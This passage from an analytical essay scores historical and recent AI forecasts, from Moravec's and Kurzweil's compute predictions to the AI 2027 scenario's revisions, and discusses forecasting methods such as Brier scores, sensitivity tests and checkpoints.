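| Hardware | Bostrom, 1998: 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008, 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024 | Right for the largest supercomputers, in 2005 and 2018 |
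| Hardware | Kurzweil, about 2000: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 in some twenty years | Wrong, since $1,000 bought about 1/180 of that in 2025 |
| Reasoning | Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, a surprise if after 2030 | Central date missed, range still open |
| Reasoning | Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Short tests passed, a long one still open |
| Reasoning | Bostrom, 1998: superhuman AI in the first third of the century | Open |
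| Physical skill | Moravec, 1999: robots with lizard-like minds do household chores by 2010 | Missed |
| Physical skill | Moravec, 1999: a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040 | Open |

The 2004 entry is a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech. By Moravec's account, it cost about $6 million and ran at more than 10 trillion operations per second. Yudkowsky's dialogue credits Moravec with having "just about nailed" this part but dates the event to 2008, so it understates how well the prediction did. For the $1,000 machine, the table uses the $699 graphics card of 2017, which a buyer would still have had to install in a computer.

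Kurzweil's case shows the risk of judging an AI forecast by its hardware predictions. He greatly overestimated how much computing money would buy, yet his date for a machine passing the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, may turn out about right. Two large errors in a forecast can cancel, and checking only the date won't reveal them. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges who talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 for five minutes took the model for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, on a much harder version with two-hour interviews, runs until 2029.

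The forecast for household robots in 2010 is the clearest miss. *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec's 1999 article, predicted machines as big as people that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Small robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale since 2002, but no household robot did all of these chores. Moravec did not change his long-range date to match the short-range one. A press profile in a collection kept by Elon University also reports that he expected robots as smart as people by 2040.

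### Did abilities arrive in the expected order?

Moravec predicted the order in which machines would match human abilities, as well as the dates. He pictured those abilities as a landscape and advancing computers as a flood, with chess and theorem-proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination among the peaks, which the water would cover by about 2048. In his 1988 book, he similarly expected that in fifty years a robot would reason "astonishingly better" than a person but perceive and move only about as well.

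*The Universal Robot*, another of his essays, explains why. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the parts of the brain that do it are poorly organised. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has made people extremely good at both without their noticing. Human skill is therefore much easier for a machine to match in chess than in walking across a cluttered room.

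Events have followed this order at the two ends of the landscape, since AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics while robots still struggle with ordinary kitchens. Levermore (2023) checked forecasts that AI experts made in 2016 and judged that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the experts expected, and games and robotics more slowly. So even eighteen years after Moravec's 1998 article, experts seem to have underestimated the gap he described.

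Moravec got the order wrong in the middle. In 1998 he saw the water already reaching theorem-proving, and he put social interaction on the peaks. Chatbots held fluent conversations by 2023, but AI didn't begin to solve important open problems in mathematics in large numbers until 2026. EQP's 1996 proof was a real success, but in a narrow branch of algebra. Conversation is only part of social interaction, but it is a large part, and Moravec's reasoning would not have led anyone to expect it so early.

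A different explanation fits these cases better. Developers could train models on an enormous supply of written text, and computers can check mathematics and code automatically, but nobody has a comparable record of hands handling objects. In this explanation, the order depends on what data and feedback are available, so robots could catch up quickly if someone finds a cheap source of both. Under Moravec's explanation, they would first need much more computing power.

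### What the reviews of past predictions counted

People often dismiss AI forecasts because they believe earlier ones failed. The largest attempt to check that belief, *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

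According to one popular theory, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. The data don't support this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy. According to another popular theory, people always predict that AI is about twenty years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) gave a wait of 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, and the analysis found no visible advantage for experts.

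The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. With groups of 62 and 33, the two shares would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Reducing ranges to midpoints also discards useful information. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 would become 2017, which a reader of the database would score as a miss.

The record of failed predictions is also one-sided, because by 2012 only forecasts of early dates could have failed. A prediction of AI in 1990 was known to be wrong by 1991, but nobody can show that a prediction of 2100 is too late until AI arrives. Until then, the known failures will all be forecasts that were too early, even if many later forecasts are also wrong.

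Exaggerated retellings make the list even more lopsided. In a separate study, Muehlhauser (2016) traced famous predictions back to their sources and found that people had exaggerated several of them. In one of the best known, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reportedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". The quote comes from a 1970 article in *Life* that also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, and Minsky denied having said it. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that need flexibility.

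Sober forecasts from the same years get much less attention. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected machines with adult human intelligence to take more than fifty years. Muehlhauser sorts the answers into three groups, and this was the most common. Those 42% have been right so far. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and that it would take 5 to 500 years.

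Muehlhauser also found that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. The collection he examined has only three published forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by Waltz, and all three extrapolate computing power. That is too few to say how often compute forecasts fail. Nor is the whole collection a fair sample, since about 70% of its 65 forecasts come from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists and a single series of interviews. (His four groups add up to 75, but 5 + 18 + 23 is 71% of 65, so the last group is probably 19 rather than the printed 29.)

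Later work has not removed these difficulties. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at forecasts of ten years or more in many fields and found that most are hard to learn from, often because they were too vague to be proved right or wrong. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had volunteers assess the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's assessment of his own record was very inaccurate, so it seems wise to have someone other than the forecaster do the scoring.

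Armstrong and Sotala also asked what kind of work a prediction assumes. They distinguished "grind", meaning steady, well-funded labour, from insight, which is far harder to schedule. A forecast of the form "Moore's law, hence AI" treats all the work as grind, so its author ought to show that no new insight is needed. Their example of an insight that nobody could time was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which AI produced in November 2026, fourteen years after they wrote. The example still holds, since hardly anyone foresaw the date, but the proof suggests that enough grind on computers can now produce some insights.

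### Scoring the recent forecasts

Cotra's 2020 forecast is easier to score than most because she attached probabilities to dates. Her median was near 2050, and she gave less than a 10% chance to the years around 2030 that many forecasters now expect. (By 2022 she had moved her own median to about 2040.) The standard way to grade such a probability is the Brier score,

score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, someone who gave it 10% will score 0.81 and someone who gave it 50% will score 0.25. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.25. The event is still open, so the final grade is too.

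More results are available for forecasts over shorter periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed eighteen months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given good forecasts.

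| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
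| AI solves a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd explains two of his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new rates, but the faster trend continued. He also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line.

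The second mistake is easy to reproduce. On an S-shaped curve, steady progress multiplies the odds of a right answer by a constant factor. Suppose the odds double every three months, starting from a score of 2%. The next score is about 4%, and a forecaster who draws a straight line through these two expects 21% after 29 months. The curve reaches 94%. (Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had warned in 1963 that people extrapolate in straight lines while technology grows exponentially, as Muehlhauser records.)

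Todd's review deserves somewhat less weight because it covers one short period in which AI accelerated. Everyone who missed the acceleration was wrong about many questions at once, so their errors are closer to one surprise than to a dozen independent ones. Todd also points out that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now. The errors were mostly in forecasts of test scores, mathematics and revenue.

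### AI 2027 and its revisions

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, was among the most aggressive forecasts of its time. In the scenario, AI fully automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. The nonprofit included many numbers so that others could check the forecast, and then checked it too.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that by the end of 2025 measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months. With more data they later raised the figure to about 75%, and Todd reports a more recent estimate of 70 to 90%. Results varied a good deal between measures. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%, less than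 a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.

The score for growth in coding time horizons depended on the version of the forecast. Horizons had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecast's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the published graph. The two figures differed because the graph contained an error.

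The authors' own expectations have since moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Expectation |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario with programming automated in 2027 |
| February 2026 | Median for automated programming: 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moves to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

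These rows aren't strictly comparable. As Todd notes, the scenario described the most likely course of events, which comes earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail. The last row also uses a harder milestone. Programming counts as automated when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

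Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute the November change mainly to one report. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues' model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%, even in the most aggressive author's version.

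They were right to take the surprise seriously, and it was hard to ignore because they had written down the 4%. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. With the same 80% share, AI's part could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times. The authors tried several other methods, most of which pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use company reports about the same few months. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

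### Right form, wrong date

A model can include the right causes and still give the wrong year. Moravec gave a small example in his 1998 exchange with Hanson, who had asked whether AI would progress faster if most researchers lost their jobs and the rest got better computers. Moravec assumed 1,000 researchers with 100-MIPS machines, a requirement of 100 million MIPS, and computing costs that halved every year. On those assumptions, the machines needed a millionfold increase in power, or about 20 doublings, so full AI would arrive in about year 20.

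| Researchers left | Computing for each, compared with today | Year in which AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 20 |
| 500 | 2× | 19 |
| 125 | 8× | 17 |
| 10 | 100× | 14 |

Moravec did not believe the last row because he thought ten people could never do enough trial and error in fourteen years. Hanson replied that the model left out how many trials AI needs and how the number of researchers affects them. If extra people never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec's arithmetic was correct, but it could not rule out this absurd plan because an important input was missing.

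Cotra's model included the important inputs, and her low figure for algorithmic progress was easy to replace. In November the AI Futures Project also kept its model, but discarded every run that did not show the 1.7-fold speed-up. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining runs was February 2027. When the project also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the median date moved later, because AI's contribution was then growing less steeply than in many of the runs.

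### Giving a range and testing the inputs

The simplest improvement on a single date is a range. In 1959, I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided it came within a century. That gives 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989, which was far too narrow. But it was sensible to set the range by multiplying and dividing, because an error in a growth rate multiplies the wait, so the uncertainty should widen as the date gets further away.

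A forecaster can find out how wide a range should be by changing one input at a time. The table starts from Moravec's figures for 1998, with 500 MIPS available to a typical AI researcher, a requirement of 100 million MIPS and an 18-month doubling time. It adds a five-year lag for software, which gives a forecast of 2029.

| Input changed | Values tried | Resulting dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Ten times lower or higher | 2024–2034 |
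| Budget | A thousand times higher, or unchanged | 2014–2029 |
| Doubling time | 12 or 24 months | 2021–2038 |
| Lag | None, or 20 years | 2024–2044 |

Forecasters have spent the most effort on the requirement, but it changes the date least. The date ranges from 2002, if every input takes its early value, to 2060, if every input takes its late value. Neither extreme is likely, because all the inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. Modern forecasters therefore use a computer to draw random values for all the inputs thousands of times, and report the dates by which 10, 50 and 90% of the results fall.

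The same test makes sense of a real revision. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought automated programming needs from three years of work to one. Suppose, for illustration, that models start at one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours. The old figures give a wait of 69 months. The faster doubling time reduces this to 50 months, and the lower target to 44. On these numbers, the growth rate mattered about three times as much as the target. (The authors' full model also lets AI speed up its own development.)

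The target is still hard to set. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to automated programming, or whether any finite one does. They added a second method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Using two methods with different weaknesses is more useful than giving a single method a very precise input.

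Armstrong and colleagues point out that a test of this kind shows how fragile a date is but not whether it is right. They suggest also imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the forecast would still hold. Moore's law does well on this second test because many companies in many countries were working to continue it. Moravec's assumption that no one would spend much on AI does badly, because a single profitable product would have made it false.

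### Checkpoints

Yudkowsky raises a more basic objection in his dialogue, which is that people can hardly ever predict more than two or three years ahead when a new technology will arrive. Two years before the first powered flight, some people still thought it was fifty years away. If he is right, even an honest range will be too wide to plan with. A forecaster can respond by writing down intermediate results that should appear well before the forecast date if the forecast is correct.

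Moravec's lizard-like robot was a useful checkpoint of this kind. In 2004 he reported that Seegrid, a company building self-navigating vehicles, used onboard computers that performed about a billion operations per second, roughly the brainpower of a guppy on his scale. Computing power was still growing, but by 2010 the expected household robots had not arrived. A forecaster who compared the two results in 2010 could have kept the hardware projection and lengthened the lag for physical skills, without waiting until 2040.

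Each checkpoint should test one part of the calculation, so that a miss shows which number needs changing. The price of 10¹⁴ operations per second tests the supply of computing power. The compute needed to match last year's best model tests algorithmic progress. The longest task that companies give AI to do unsupervised tests whether benchmark scores carry over to real work. For each checkpoint, the forecaster writes down the date, the exact measure, the expected range and how the forecast would change if the result fell outside that range. The 4% in the AI Futures Project's August model largely served this purpose, and a new forecast followed in less than three months.
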